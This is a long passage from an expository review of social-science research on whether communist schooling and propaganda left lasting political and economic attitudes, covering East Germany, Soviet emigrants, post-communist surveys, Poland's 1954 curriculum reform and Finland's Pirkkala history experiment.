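It seems odd that socialist schooling would lead men to support the AfD, a radical-right party that was founded only in 2013 and whose politics East German schools did not promote. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *Demonstrations, Democracy and Dreams Deferred* describes how the party has taken over the language of the 1989 protests against the East German government, including the chant "We are the people". In the 2025 federal election, the AfD won 38.6 per cent of the vote in the eastern state of Thuringia, nearly double its national share.

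Elsayed and colleagues treat support for the AfD as a sign of opposition to the current political system, not of attachment to the old one. Earlier research suggests that people often turn against the ideology of a fallen dictatorship, so schooling might instead have provoked a reaction against socialism. But that reaction should have made men more willing to call the GDR a dictatorship, and more schooling made them less willing.

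A better explanation may be that the lessons against the West lasted longer than the lessons in favor of socialism. East German schools taught that capitalism was unjust and Western democracy a sham. Men could go on believing this after giving up on socialism, and then vote for whichever party attacked the Western order most fiercely. However, the three outcomes come from different surveys, so it isn't known whether the men who defended the GDR were the same men who supported the AfD.

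None of this clearly measures loyalty. The dictatorship question comes closest, but it measures how people classify the GDR, not whether they want it back. A man who denies that it was a dictatorship may be attached to the state, or he may resent West Germans passing judgement on his early life.

### The effect on careers

Men's careers suggest another reason for their lasting discontent. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella used the rule that East German children who turned six by 31 May started school that September, while those who turned six later waited another year. By reunification, someone born in May 1975 had therefore received a year more of socialist education than someone born in June. They compared East Germans born on either side of the cutoff with West Germans born at the same times, to remove any effect of starting school at an older age.

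The study looked at people born from 1971 to 1977 when they were 31 or older. An extra year of socialist education made both men and women less likely to get a university degree. Among men born from 1971 to 1973, it also lowered wages and the chance of having a managerial or professional job, but raised the chance of being employed. Among men born from 1974 to 1977, it reduced working hours and the chance of being employed. It had no such effects on women's work.

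The reasons probably differ between the two groups. For those born from 1971 to 1973, an extra year often meant going through the old system's political selection for high schools and apprenticeships. Between 1994 and 2011, the German government compensated 67,400 people whose education or career the East German authorities had blocked for political reasons. The younger group had not reached that stage, and for them an extra year meant more time in classrooms that discouraged initiative.

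East German schooling harmed careers only among men, and its effect on political attitudes also lasted only in men. A man who did badly in the new economy might dislike it and remember the GDR fondly even if he had forgotten his civics lessons. However, Elsayed and colleagues, using a different method, found no effect of East German schooling on employment, income or reliance on welfare for either sex. The two studies' findings on men are hard to reconcile. Until someone explains the disagreement, disappointment at work remains a serious alternative to lasting indoctrination as an explanation for men's attitudes.

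Cheruvu used the same school-entry date to study trust in the Federal Constitutional Court, the parliament and the federal government. The study focused on people born from 1973 to 1982 and used five ALLBUS surveys from between 2000 and 2018. An extra year of school after the fall of the Wall had no consistent effect on trust in the first four surveys. In 2018, it raised trust in all three institutions, and eight of the nine estimates were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. People with the extra year also rated their own finances more highly.

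Cheruvu suggests that democratic schooling improved people's prospects, and that they came to trust the institutions once they had benefited. This would explain the delay, since the youngest were only 20 in 2002 and had little work experience. But the pattern appears in only one of five surveys, so it could also be due to chance, and the nine estimates are not independent because they use many of the same people. If the effect is real, it comes more from how people fared as adults under the new system than from what they absorbed as children.

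### What East Germans expect from the state

Research on economic attitudes covers a wider range of ages. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and forecast that the difference would disappear in one to two generations. It used a survey that followed the same households and asked them in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care.

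The 2006 version of *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, estimated that in 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer "mainly the state", after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification, or between about 2010 and 2030. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds and a third from younger people replacing older ones.

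Schools can't be the whole explanation for the gap. It was widest among older people, reaching 21 to 49 points among those born in or before 1930. They were at least 15 when the war ended, so few of them can have had much East German schooling. Their views must have come mainly from adult life, either through propaganda or from getting used to a state that provided almost everything. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to believe that social conditions determine people's opportunities, a central idea of communist teaching, but allowing for this belief made the gap only slightly smaller. Dependence on money from richer parts of Germany accounted for about another quarter of the gap.

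Comparing East and West also assumes that the two populations were alike before the country was divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that they already differed before the Second World War and that the fifth of the East German population who fled west before 1961 were not a random sample. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's main defence is that fixed differences between people can't explain why individuals changed their minds after reunification. The wider East-West gap among older people is a weaker defence, because they were also old enough to choose whether to flee. Elsayed and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing East Germans with one another.

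The forecast was too optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added 2017 answers to the same questions and found that East Germans were still more in favour of state provision in all five areas. The gaps had narrowed much more slowly since 2002 than before. The gap on support for the sick, for example, shrank by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points. At 0.1 points a year, it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gives 144 years for support for the old and 208 for support for people needing care. Only the gap on unemployment was on course to close by about 2025.

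These dates shouldn't be taken literally, since the first forecast failed because it assumed a constant pace. The gap did not narrow significantly after 2002 among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, which is more informative than the dates. Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. West Germans had meanwhile become more favourable to state provision, so East Germans were not simply moving towards a fixed Western view.

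East Germans could share much of the GDR's view of what a state should do without being loyal to it. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln divided East Germans into supporters of the old regime, who had joined the party or worked in sensitive public jobs; opponents, who had taken part in the protests of 1989 and 1990; and everyone else. In 1997, even the opponents favoured state provision more than West Germans did, significantly so in four of the five areas. Supporters tended to be further still from West German opinion.

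Votes for the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the successor to East Germany's ruling party, are a closer measure of loyalty. According to Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, the PDS won about 20 per cent of the vote in the East in 1998 and only 1 or 2 per cent in the West. Its share in the East fell substantially at the next election, in 2002, and the Social Democrats apparently benefited. The decline suggests that many PDS voters were not deeply attached to the party.

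### Competing socialisation

In *Dictators and Their Subjects*, Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020) offer a general account, which they call competing socialisation, of why some people keep what a regime taught them and others don't. A regime's schools and media influence people's views, but so do churches, trade unions, other organisations, family and friends, any of which can reinforce or undermine the official message. West German television was one rival influence in the East. People may accept the regime's message, withdraw from politics or turn against what they were taught.

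After a regime falls, its message still competes with the new government's. On this account, the old attitudes last longest in people who had absorbed them most strongly, for example because their parents supported the regime and they belonged to its organisations. How long they last also depends on how different the new government's message is, how committed its leaders are to spreading it and whether life improves under them. The slow change among former supporters of the GDR fits the prediction that strongly absorbed attitudes last longest. The possible link between men's careers and their attitudes would fit the prediction that it matters whether life improves.

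Elsayed and colleagues use the same idea to explain the difference between men and women. Schooling had affected both sexes similarly in 1989 and 1990, so the difference must have arisen later. Women's higher church attendance therefore can't explain it, though it may explain why surveys of communist countries as a group have found slightly weaker effects on women. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that East German women were more exposed to the new system's influences or adapted to it more readily. As evidence, they show that among East Germans who completed part of their education after reunification, women increasingly outperformed men, whereas the sexes had done about equally well among people born before 1971.

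They describe this evidence as only suggestive. Educational success may show that young women took advantage of new opportunities, but it doesn't show that this changed their politics. Women born before 1971 mostly had no chance to respond in the same way, so their adaptability can't be measured by educational success. It is also unclear which women changed when the effect disappeared. Those with more East German schooling may have abandoned what they had learned, or those with less may have grown just as critical of the new system. Surveys in Taiwan followed the same cohorts and showed which group's views had changed, but a similar comparison isn't possible in East Germany because the questions changed between 1990 and 2016.

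The framework can fit almost any result after the fact. If the attitudes had lasted only in women, unequal burdens at home or the loss of state childcare could have served as the competing influence. A proper test would require measuring people's exposure to particular influences after 1990 and predicting in advance whose views would change.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln examined family influence more directly by studying nearly 900 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from the GDR leaned more towards state provision in all five areas, but the difference was statistically significant only for provision for families (at the 5 per cent level) and old age (at the 10 per cent level). Being born in the East made no clear difference once parents' origins were taken into account. Young people's views also correlated strongly with their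 parents' views in both West and East German families.

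## Surveys of people who lived under Soviet and other communist rule

Researchers could compare East Germans with West Germans, but they had no similar non-communist counterpart for the Soviet Union. They also could not question Soviet citizens freely while the country existed, so they interviewed people who had left. After 1989 they could survey people who had stayed, in more than a dozen countries that had spent different lengths of time under communism.

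### Refugees from Stalin's Soviet Union

During the Cold War, outsiders disagreed about how loyal Soviet citizens were. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *People under communism; Loyalty of the Soviet people*, a radio talk by a Harvard specialist, describes two extreme views: that the population was solidly behind the regime, as Soviet propaganda claimed, and that only terror kept it from revolting.

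In 1950 and 1951, a Harvard team interviewed more than 3,000 Soviet refugees in Europe and the United States, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 99* (2011). The historian Engerman says the US Air Force paid Harvard about $1 million for the research. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer published the main results in *The Soviet Citizen* in 1959.

Among these refugees, the young and well educated were the most supportive of the Soviet system, and the older and less educated were far more critical, according to Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*. An indoctrinating state would hope for this result, since the young had received all their schooling under the Soviet system. But the least hostile refugees had also gained the most from the revolution, so gratitude or self-interest could explain the pattern equally well.

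Some children heard a different message at home. Two of the Harvard researchers described a refugee they called Oleg, whose parents silently opposed the regime. According to Time's *Medicine* column, school turned him into a fanatical member of the Pioneers, the communist organisation for children, and an ardent admirer of Stalin. His parents gradually changed his mind as he grew older. One case can't show how often this happened, and a boy who stayed loyal would have been less likely to become a refugee.

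### Emigrants from Brezhnev's Soviet Union

In the 1970s the Soviet Union let tens of thousands of people leave, most of them Jews. Interviewers for the Soviet Interview Project, directed by the economist James Millar, questioned 2,793 emigrants who had reached the United States between 1979 and 1982. Applying to emigrate usually disrupted people's lives, so the interviewers asked about each person's "last normal period", the five years before the plan to leave began to affect their life.

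By this time the young and well educated had become the most critical. They were less satisfied with their lives than older and less educated emigrants, although they reported receiving more than their share of the material benefits. Support for state control of the economy fell with each additional level of education, even between primary and secondary school, and so did support for the power of the state over individual rights. People who received greater material rewards tended to be more supportive, but Millar thought rewards had not kept pace with education.

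This does not fit well with the idea that more time in Soviet schools produced more loyalty. De Vera and colleagues similarly found that longer schooling in China seems to have made people more sceptical. The Soviet figures, however, are simple comparisons between people who differed in many other ways.

The reversal since the Harvard interviews may be smaller than it looks. People in their twenties in 1950 were in their fifties by 1980, so the young refugees and older emigrants who were relatively supportive belonged partly to the same generation. Their experiences may have shaped their views more than their schooling did. Older emigrants called Stalin's time the worst period of Soviet history and were more forgiving of later failings because life had become more peaceful and prosperous.

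Younger emigrants thought Brezhnev's time was the worst. Millar suggests that their history lessons, which gave only a sanitised version of Stalin's rule, may have contributed to this. If he is right, hiding the terror made the later leadership look worse than it would have if young people had known about it.

Membership of official social and political organisations was evidently a poor guide to loyalty. Successful young people belonged to these organisations at higher rates than others their age, but they were also the most likely to listen to the BBC, read *samizdat* (illegal literature that people copied and passed around) or refuse to vote.

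Some emigrants who were hostile to the Soviet system still supported parts of it. Eighteen per cent of the sample said the United States could learn nothing from the Soviet Union, but 48 per cent of this group strongly favoured state medical care, and nearly three in ten favoured state ownership of heavy industry. Support for private agriculture, however, was heavy among all the ethnic groups in the sample. Soviet teaching had defended both state medicine and collective farms, but emigrants may have continued to support state medicine because it had served them tolerably well and rejected collective farming because they associated it with empty shops.

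### How far to trust people who left

People who leave a country are likely to think worse of it than people who stay, but the two samples were less one-sided than that suggests. Most of the Harvard refugees had not set out to leave the Soviet Union but had been taken by the Germans as prisoners of war or workers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scholar's Examination of the Soviet*. They had, however, chosen not to go back, and they had reason to be careful about their answers. Bauer recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953) that they feared Soviet agents and worried about spoiling their chances of entering the United States. The second fear gave them a motive to sound anti-Soviet.

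The later emigrants cited family or friends as a reason for leaving in 48 per cent of interviews, religion or ethnicity in 46 per cent, politics in 43 per cent and economic reasons in 27 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent had taken part in protests or similar actions. Fifty-nine per cent had been at least somewhat satisfied with their Soviet standard of living, and those who had followed a relative's decision to emigrate had been more satisfied than those who had made the decision.

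Millar's team checked the answers in several ways. Family members who had lived together in the Soviet Union gave similar accounts of their flat, income and spending, even though interviewers usually questioned them separately. The sample's average living space, working hours and family size were close to official Soviet figures. At least three quarters of the emigrants were Jewish, but Donna Bahry, a political scientist on the team, found that answers varied with the strength of Jewish identity mainly on questions about ethnicity, and hardly varied with it on state medical care.

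These checks are better evidence that the emigrants were honest and remembered accurately than that they were representative. *Soviet Interview Project, 1979-1985* (Millar, Anderson and colleagues, 1987) defines the population its sample represents as adult Europeans in large and medium-sized Soviet cities. That leaves out villagers and most of Central Asia. Millar accepts that the percentages cannot represent Soviet opinion as a whole, but argues that relationships, such as the one between education and support for the regime, may still be accurate.

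That argument needs an extra assumption, because the choice to emigrate can also distort relationships between variables. Suppose that half the graduates and half the manual workers in a city dislike the regime. If graduates leave only when they dislike it, while workers leave to follow relatives regardless of their views, a survey of emigrants will find that all the graduates but only half the workers are hostile. Education would appear to increase hostility even though it had no effect. Looking separately at people who left only to follow relatives would be a good test of whether this happened.

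Comparing the two projects is even riskier, because who ended up in one sample depended on the war and who ended up in the other depended on Soviet emigration policy. Reanalysing the Harvard questionnaires is also difficult because the original data cards have disappeared, although Kluckhohn and Bahry (1992) archived recoded versions of the life history interviews in *Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, 1950-1951*. The most convincing finding from the emigrants is that people could reject the Soviet regime and keep some of its principles.

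### Counting years under communism

After communist rule ended, researchers could look for its effects among people who had never left. In *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014) counted the years each person had lived under communism from the age of six. They used surveys from 14 formerly communist countries, conducted in 1990–92 and 1998–2001, with about 27,000 answers on democracy and 24,000 on capitalism.

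Older people had usually lived under communism for longer, so the effect of those years was hard to separate from the effect of age. To separate the two, Pop-Eleches and Tucker used the fact that communism began at different times in different places, which meant that people of the same age could have lived under it for different lengths of time. The figures below are for people surveyed in 1990, with communist rule in Poland dated from 1945.

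| Age in 1990 | Years under communism since age six, Poland | Years under communism since age six, Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 50 | 44 | 44 |
| 70 | 45 | 64 |

A Pole of 70 has one more year of exposure to communism than a Pole of 50, but a Russian of 70 has 20 more than a Russian of 50. If only age mattered, the gap in opinion between 50-year-olds and 70-year-olds should be the same in both countries, but if years under communism mattered, it should be wider in Russia. The later surveys also help separate the effects of age and exposure, because someone aged 30 in 2000 had about 14 years of exposure, ten fewer than someone aged 30 in 1990.

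Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that 30 more years under communism was associated with half a standard deviation less support for democracy. When they compared only people in the same country and survey year, the estimate fell to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Thirty more years was also associated with a quarter of a standard deviation less support for capitalism, and this estimate changed little under the same comparison.

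These effects are modest for most of a working life spent under communist rule. They are about the size of the change in Chinese students' trust in government after three years with new textbooks, though the Chinese effect had little time to fade before it was measured.

More exposure was associated with less support for democracy in all 14 countries except East Germany, and with less support for capitalism in all except Slovenia. Dropping any one country from the analysis made no important difference to the results.

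The method still assumes that ageing changes opinions at the same steady rate everywhere. In the Catalan study, a different assumption about ageing made an apparent effect of schooling nearly disappear. The evidence here is stronger because it compares countries, whereas the Catalan study covered only one region. But elderly Russians differed from elderly Poles in more than their years under communism. They had lived through different famines, purges and occupations, and adjusting for a country's average level of support doesn't remove influences that affected only its older people.

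Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that the later hard-line years and the years of stagnant, careerist communism had more effect than Stalinist years, at least in comparisons within countries. Years of reform had almost no effect. They had expected Stalinist years to have the strongest effect, because propaganda was then most intense and dissent most dangerous. They suggest that Stalinism may have convinced some people and repelled others, so that the two reactions largely cancelled out.

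### Communist values after communism

In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Pop-Eleches and Tucker used the World Values Survey to compare attitudes in formerly communist countries with those in the rest of the world. On average, people in formerly communist countries supported democracy and markets less and state welfare more. They were no more supportive of equality between men and women, although communist governments had promised it.

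People anywhere might hold such views if they lived in similar conditions. To test this, Pop-Eleches and Tucker adjusted for present-day incomes, education and political institutions, and for how developed each country had been before communism. Some of these adjustments narrowed the gaps, but adjusting for pre-communist conditions roughly doubled the gaps in views on democracy and markets. The number of years a person had lived under communism was a better predictor of their views.

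Living under communist rule involved much more than indoctrination. As in East Germany, people who had lived under it for longer had also relied on the state for longer, and may have come to favour state welfare without believing the propaganda.

The collapse of the old economy is another complication because it hit older people hardest. In the early 1990s, their support for democracy and markets fell more steeply than that of younger people, and their support for state welfare rose more sharply. These trends reversed from the late 1990s as conditions improved. The years people had spent under communism had not changed, so part of the earlier gap must have come from the transition. In *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview with the research centre ZOiS, Pop-Eleches replied that attitudes were fairly uniform across countries whose transitions went very differently.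 The transition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though this doesn't show how much of the pattern schools and propaganda caused.

How long the differences lasted depended on the subject. The gap in support for markets had disappeared by 2007, and people who were children or adolescents when communism fell had come to favour markets more than people of the same age elsewhere. The gaps on democracy and welfare remained 20 years after the collapse, even among people who had lived only briefly under communism. Pop-Eleches and Tucker attribute the lasting gap on welfare largely to parents passing on their views.

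### Childhood and adult years

*Communism's Shadow* also distinguishes between years lived under communism at ages 6 to 17 and years lived under it as an adult. The results differ by topic.

| Attitude | Expected communist effect | Which years had that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Support for democracy | Lower | Adult years only |
| Support for markets | Lower | Both, with an adult year counting about twice as much |
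| Support for state welfare | Higher | Both, with an adult year counting about twice as much |
| Support for gender equality | Higher | Childhood years only |

Pop-Eleches and Tucker think this challenges the impressionable years hypothesis, because it is hard to see why adults would resist indoctrination less than children. They suggest that adults may have experienced more intense indoctrination. A lesson on central planning means little to a ten-year-old, whereas an adult works in a planned economy and depends on the state for a flat.

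Gender equality could be an exception because schools practised it more than the rest of society did. Most teachers were women, while men ran the factories and the government. Adults heard the same slogans as pupils but could see that they were untrue.

Pop-Eleches and Tucker offer a second, more speculative explanation, in which schools mainly taught children that the state was always right, and adults who had learned not to question it later accepted whatever doctrine it gave them. Such schooling would suit a regime that might need to change its doctrine. Consistent with this explanation, years under communism affected views on markets more among people who had gone to communist schools than among those educated earlier. But people educated before communism were also older and had known another system, so the difference does not show that schools taught deference.

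The challenge to the hypothesis is weaker than it first appears, because *Communism's Shadow* counts everyone aged 18 or over as an adult, while Krosnick and Alwin placed the sensitive period in late adolescence and early adulthood. Much of the "adult" effect could come from people's early twenties, which would support the hypothesis. Dividing adult life into shorter periods would test this, but would require even more data.

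Pop-Eleches and Tucker's 2014 article found nearly the opposite. In its stricter comparison, childhood years under communism lowered support for democracy, while adult years had no effect. Childhood years had a clear effect on support for capitalism, and adult years had a weaker, less certain one. The article used different questions and stopped in 2001, while the book's surveys continued for most of another decade. Childhood exposure can't exceed 12 years and is closely correlated with age, so small changes in the model might shift the estimated effect from one period to the other. The evidence that more years under communism changed people's views is much stronger than the evidence about which years mattered.

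### Religion and resistance

If a regime's teaching has to compete with other influences, churches should have been among the strongest of them. *Communism's Shadow* found that years under communism had less effect on views about democracy, markets and gender equality among Catholics and among people who often attended religious services. The same was not true of views about welfare.

The 2014 article compared denominations rather than levels of attendance. The effect of each year under communist rule on support for democracy was nearly twice as large among Orthodox Christians as among Protestants. The effect on support for capitalism was about twice as large among Orthodox Christians as among Catholics, and close to zero among Protestants. Orthodox churches have traditionally been more accommodating to rulers, which may be why they offered less protection.

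Church attendance is harder to interpret than denomination. Communist governments promoted atheism, so a person who still went to church in 1990 had resisted one part of the official message. Churchgoing may have protected people from the rest of it, or people who were hard to persuade may have been more likely to keep going. Denomination has less of this problem because most people inherit it, but it also varies with region and history.

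Years under communism had less effect on views about democracy and gender equality in countries that had been richer and more literate beforehand. The effect on views about markets was stronger among people with a parent who had been in the Communist Party. Religious practice, education and family background mostly changed the size of the effect rather than removing it.

### Taking Marxism-Leninism out of Polish schools

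A reform in Poland allows a narrower test of classroom indoctrination. From 1948, Polish schools taught Marxist-Leninist material in almost every subject. Primary pupils, for example, heard a story about an American millionaire who left his fortune to his dog while children nearby lived in poverty. After Stalin's death, the government removed this material, starting in the 1954–55 school year, and left the rest of the curriculum unchanged.

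Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska used school-entry dates in *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School* (2020), as Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella did for East Germany. Polish children started school in the September of the year they turned seven. A child born in November 1945 started in 1952 and had two years of the old lessons before the reform, one more than a child born in January 1946, who started in 1953. To remove any effect of starting school at an older age, the economists subtracted the gap between autumn and winter births among children who started after the reform and so had only the new lessons.

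The 2002 census recorded what roughly 200,000 of these people were doing in their fifties. The table shows the gain for each year of the new lessons taught in place of the old ones.

| Outcome | Share of the sample | Gain per year without the old material |
|---|---|---|
| Completed secondary education | 38% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Completed university | 15% | +1.1 percentage points |
| In work | 47% | +1.5 percentage points |

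The published version, *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school* (Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska, 2024), likewise reports more secondary and university education and more participation in work about 50 years later.

The study measures education and work, so it cannot show whether the old lessons had made pupils loyal or whether dropping them made pupils less so. The economists think the new schools rewarded curiosity and ambition where the old ones had rewarded obedience, but the census has no data on these traits. If they are right, the old lessons changed how people approached their lives, whether or not the lessons also changed their politics.

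The reform also cut the school week from 29 hours to 26. The economists argue that less teaching, if it had any effect, would have harmed pupils and made the estimates too low. But shorter hours might also have made school more bearable for children who would otherwise have left early. Another problem is that most of the affected children were born during or just after the German occupation, when a few months' difference in birth date could have meant very different conditions in infancy. Comparing them with the later-born group would not reveal this.

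The economists found no such gains from the reform of 1989–90, which ended communist civics and compulsory Russian. They attribute this to how little indoctrination was left by then. Many teachers had supported Solidarity, the independent trade union that opposed the government, and pupils, parents and teachers had stopped taking the ideological courses seriously. The amount of indoctrination people received in a year under communist rule evidently varied, even within one country.

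### Authoritarian lessons and strong leaders

More educated people are usually less supportive of strong leaders. Lindskog and Carelli (2024), in *Children of the State*, tested whether this depends on what schools teach. They matched survey answers from 49,469 people in 29 European countries with the education laws in force when each person was ten. They classed a curriculum as authoritarian if the law required training in a nationalist or regime ideology, or devotion to a leader, without democratic or neutral civics alongside it.

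Respondents said whether obedience and respect for authority were the most important virtues for children to learn, and whether loyalty to its leaders was what the country needed most. Lindskog and Carelli combined the answers into a scale from 2 to 10, with higher scores meaning more opposition to these views. Each step up a seven-step ladder of education added 0.28 points for people who had grown up without an authoritarian curriculum, but only 0.16 for those who had grown up with one. Requiring teachers to hold the regime's ideology also weakened the link between education and opposition, though by less. A similar analysis of more than 100,000 people in the World Values Survey gave comparable results.

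Not everyone with an authoritarian curriculum came to favour strong leaders. Lindskog and Carelli estimate that, among people on the lowest step of education, those who had grown up with such a curriculum were about half a point more opposed to strong leadership than the others. They were less opposed only on the top two steps, by up to 0.2 points. Living under a dictatorship may have put people off strong leaders, and long exposure to its schools may have partly offset this. The classification of curricula rests on laws, which teachers may not have followed.

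To better isolate the effect of schooling, Lindskog and Carelli studied 19 reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling in 15 countries, comparing people born just before and just after the cutoff for each reform. In democratic school systems, the reforms raised opposition to strong leaders by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. In authoritarian systems, which included the right-wing dictatorships in Spain and Portugal as well as communist countries, the estimated effect was −0.09 points and not statistically significant.

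Lindskog and Carelli find the negative sign reassuring, but the authoritarian group contained only 2,542 people, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. As with East German men and women, separate results for the two groups also don't prove that the groups differ. The study makes it likely that authoritarian schools do less than democratic ones to turn pupils against strong leaders, but the evidence that they create support for such leaders is weak.

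### Loyalty to the Soviet state at its end

None of these studies measures loyalty to the Soviet state. A Russian in 1995 could have wanted free hospitals and a strong leader and still been glad that the Soviet Union had ended.

Surveys taken near the end of Soviet rule found opinions that Soviet schools had not encouraged. Gibson, Duch and Tedin questioned 504 people in the Moscow region in February and March 1990 for *Democratic Values and the Transformation of the Soviet Union* and found fairly widespread support for competitive elections and many democratic rights. Duch (1993) argued that these democratic values were a more promising basis for free-market reform than belief in markets, because Russian culture had been collectivist even before the revolution.

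This is compatible with the later finding that longer exposure to communism was associated with less support for democracy, because support can be fairly high overall and still be lower among people with more exposure. The economic collapse of the 1990s then reduced support further. The Moscow region was also not typical of the Soviet Union.

Two votes in Ukraine in 1991 give a more direct indication of attachment to the Soviet Union. In March, about 70 per cent of voters supported keeping it as a renewed federation. In December, after a failed coup in Moscow, more than 90 per cent voted for independence. The questions were different, and a vote for a "renewed" union may have been a vote for reform. But people deeply attached to the Soviet state are unlikely to have abandoned it within nine months. Some had probably hidden their views for years, which is how the economist Timur Kuran explained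 why the revolutions of 1989 were so sudden.

Many Russians have told pollsters that they regret the Soviet collapse. This is weak evidence of lasting loyalty, because people may miss their savings, their security or their country's standing in the world. Regret expressed decades later also can't show how they felt in 1991, when few of them tried to save the Soviet Union.

In other countries too, people held communist values without being loyal to communist rulers. Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and less than six months later a large majority voted for what Pop-Eleches and Tucker call a thinly disguised successor to the Communist Party. Law and Justice in Poland and Fidesz in Hungary have won elections while fiercely denouncing communism. Pop-Eleches noted in a 2019 article on the political science site Good Authority that both parties stood to the left of their main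 opponents on economic policy. They could therefore appeal to voters who still expected the state to provide for them, including those who hated the communist regime that had taught them to expect it.

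## Trials on pupils and soldiers, and studies of prisoners of war

In surveys of people who lived under communism, the effects of official teaching are hard to separate from those of everything else the system did to them. Researchers can isolate the effect of teaching better when an authority indoctrinates a small, clearly defined group and leaves similar people alone. This happened to schoolchildren in the Finnish municipality of Pirkkala in the 1970s and to American soldiers during the Second World War. In the Korean War, Chinese captors had far more control over their prisoners, but researchers had no similar group to compare the prisoners with.

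### Marxist history lessons in Pirkkala

Between 1973 and 1975, two year groups of fifth-graders in Pirkkala learned history from a duplicated handout with a Marxist slant. Psychologists at the University of Tampere designed the experiment and Finland's national school board paid for it, according to Rautiainen (2016) in *Puhdasta ideologista aivopesua* ("Pure ideological brainwashing"), a review of Jari Leskinen's history of the affair. In *Kartta vinossa 1970-luvun miinakentällä*, another review of the book, Seuri finds it credible that the designers cared less about what the children learned than about whether their worldview developed in the right direction. The basic message was that the Soviet Union was good and the United States bad.

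The designers had planned a five-year experiment. In spring 1975, Kullervo Rainio, a conservative member of parliament and professor of social psychology, attacked the lessons as one-sided and secret. The education minister disowned them, and the experiment ended after two years.

Half a century later, the economists Jaakko Meriläinen and Matti Mitrunen used register data to compare the pupils with a group who had used an ordinary history textbook. In their working paper *Communism in the Classroom* (2025), they found that the former Pirkkala pupils earned about 10 per cent less as adults. They had more often gone into lower-paid and more left-leaning occupations, including teaching and care work. The lessons had no substantial effect on how much schooling they completed or on their measured ability, so a worse education doesn't seem to explain the lower pay. In Poland, by contrast, Costa-Font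 and colleagues found that Marxist-Leninist lessons held back pupils' education as well as their employment.

Earnings records don't show whether someone took a worse-paid job on principle, which would be good evidence of a deeply held belief. People also become teachers and nurses because they want secure work or dislike competition. A follow-up survey by Meriläinen and Mitrunen suggested that the former pupils were less satisfied with their jobs and more negative about the market economy. The survey is the most direct evidence on whether the lessons changed the pupils' beliefs, but it is only suggestive. The study also provides little evidence about loyalty, because the lessons criticised Finland's kind of economy and didn't teach devotion to its government.

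### Whether the handout was responsible

Meriläinen and Mitrunen attribute the results to the history teaching. They counted words in the handout and found many more socialist terms than in the ordinary textbook. They also argue that Pirkkala was politically and economically similar to the rest of Finland, that its schools hired no special teachers for the experiment, and that differences in funding or teaching time can't explain the results.

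Rantala (2025), in *Taloustieteilijät arvioivat marxilaisen koulukokeilun vaikutuksia* ("Economists assess the effects of a Marxist school experiment"), doubts that a few history lessons a week could change people's careers. In other research, adults have said that school history had little influence on their thinking, and young people seem to absorb more history from home and popular culture. The handout was also smudgy, experts thought it educationally substandard, and the pupils criticised it.

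The pupils' teachers may have mattered more. In Finland, class teachers rather than history specialists taught the fifth grade, and they taught the same children most other subjects too. Rantala argues that if these teachers had embraced the experiment's aims, they probably brought a message of equality and social justice into everything they taught. Meriläinen and Mitrunen did not look into the teachers' backgrounds. Showing that the schools hired nobody specially doesn't rule out this influence, because the existing teachers could have been enthusiastic.

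Sources disagree on how much of the timetable the experiment covered. Rantala writes that the aims and content of the other subjects stayed the same, whereas Seuri, summarising Leskinen's book, reports one-sided criticism of capitalism in five subjects. If Leskinen is right, the pupils received more one-sided teaching, which makes a lasting effect more plausible but harder to attribute to the history handout. Leskinen's account calls for some caution because, according to Seuri, it largely adopts the view of the experiment's opponents at the time, and a foundation that had fought communism during the Cold War helped fund the research.

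A government that wants to know whether indoctrination works may not need to know whether the handout or the teachers persuaded people, since a real programme would use both. But the distinction is important for predicting how well the same handout would work if bored or hostile teachers used it.

### What one municipality can prove

FEE's *The Long Shadow of Communist Indoctrination* (2025), an article from an American free-market foundation, puts the number of pupils at 221. That is enough to detect a 10 per cent difference in earnings if individual luck is the only source of error. Suppose that people's long-run earnings have a standard deviation of 50 per cent of the average, and that the comparison group is very large. The uncertainty in the average of 221 people, measured by its standard error, is then:

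50 ÷ √221 ≈ 3.4 per cent

A shortfall of 10 per cent would be about three standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce. But the pupils also had a municipality in common. A local employer may have closed as they were starting work, or a popular teacher may have steered many of them towards the caring professions. Suppose that such local influences commonly push a group's earnings 4 per cent above or below those of similar groups elsewhere. The standard error then becomes:

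√(3.4² + 4²) ≈ 5.2 per cent

The same shortfall is now just under two standard errors from zero, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The figures for the spread of earnings and the local influences are invented to illustrate a real difficulty. Tracing more pupils from the same schools would reduce only the error from the spread of earnings. Researchers would need more municipalities to reduce the error from local influences, but only one tried the experiment.

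The scandal is another possible cause. These children learned at eleven or twelve that politicians and newspapers thought someone had tried to brainwash them, and their parents and later teachers may have treated them differently as a result. Comparing them with children elsewhere cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the scandal.

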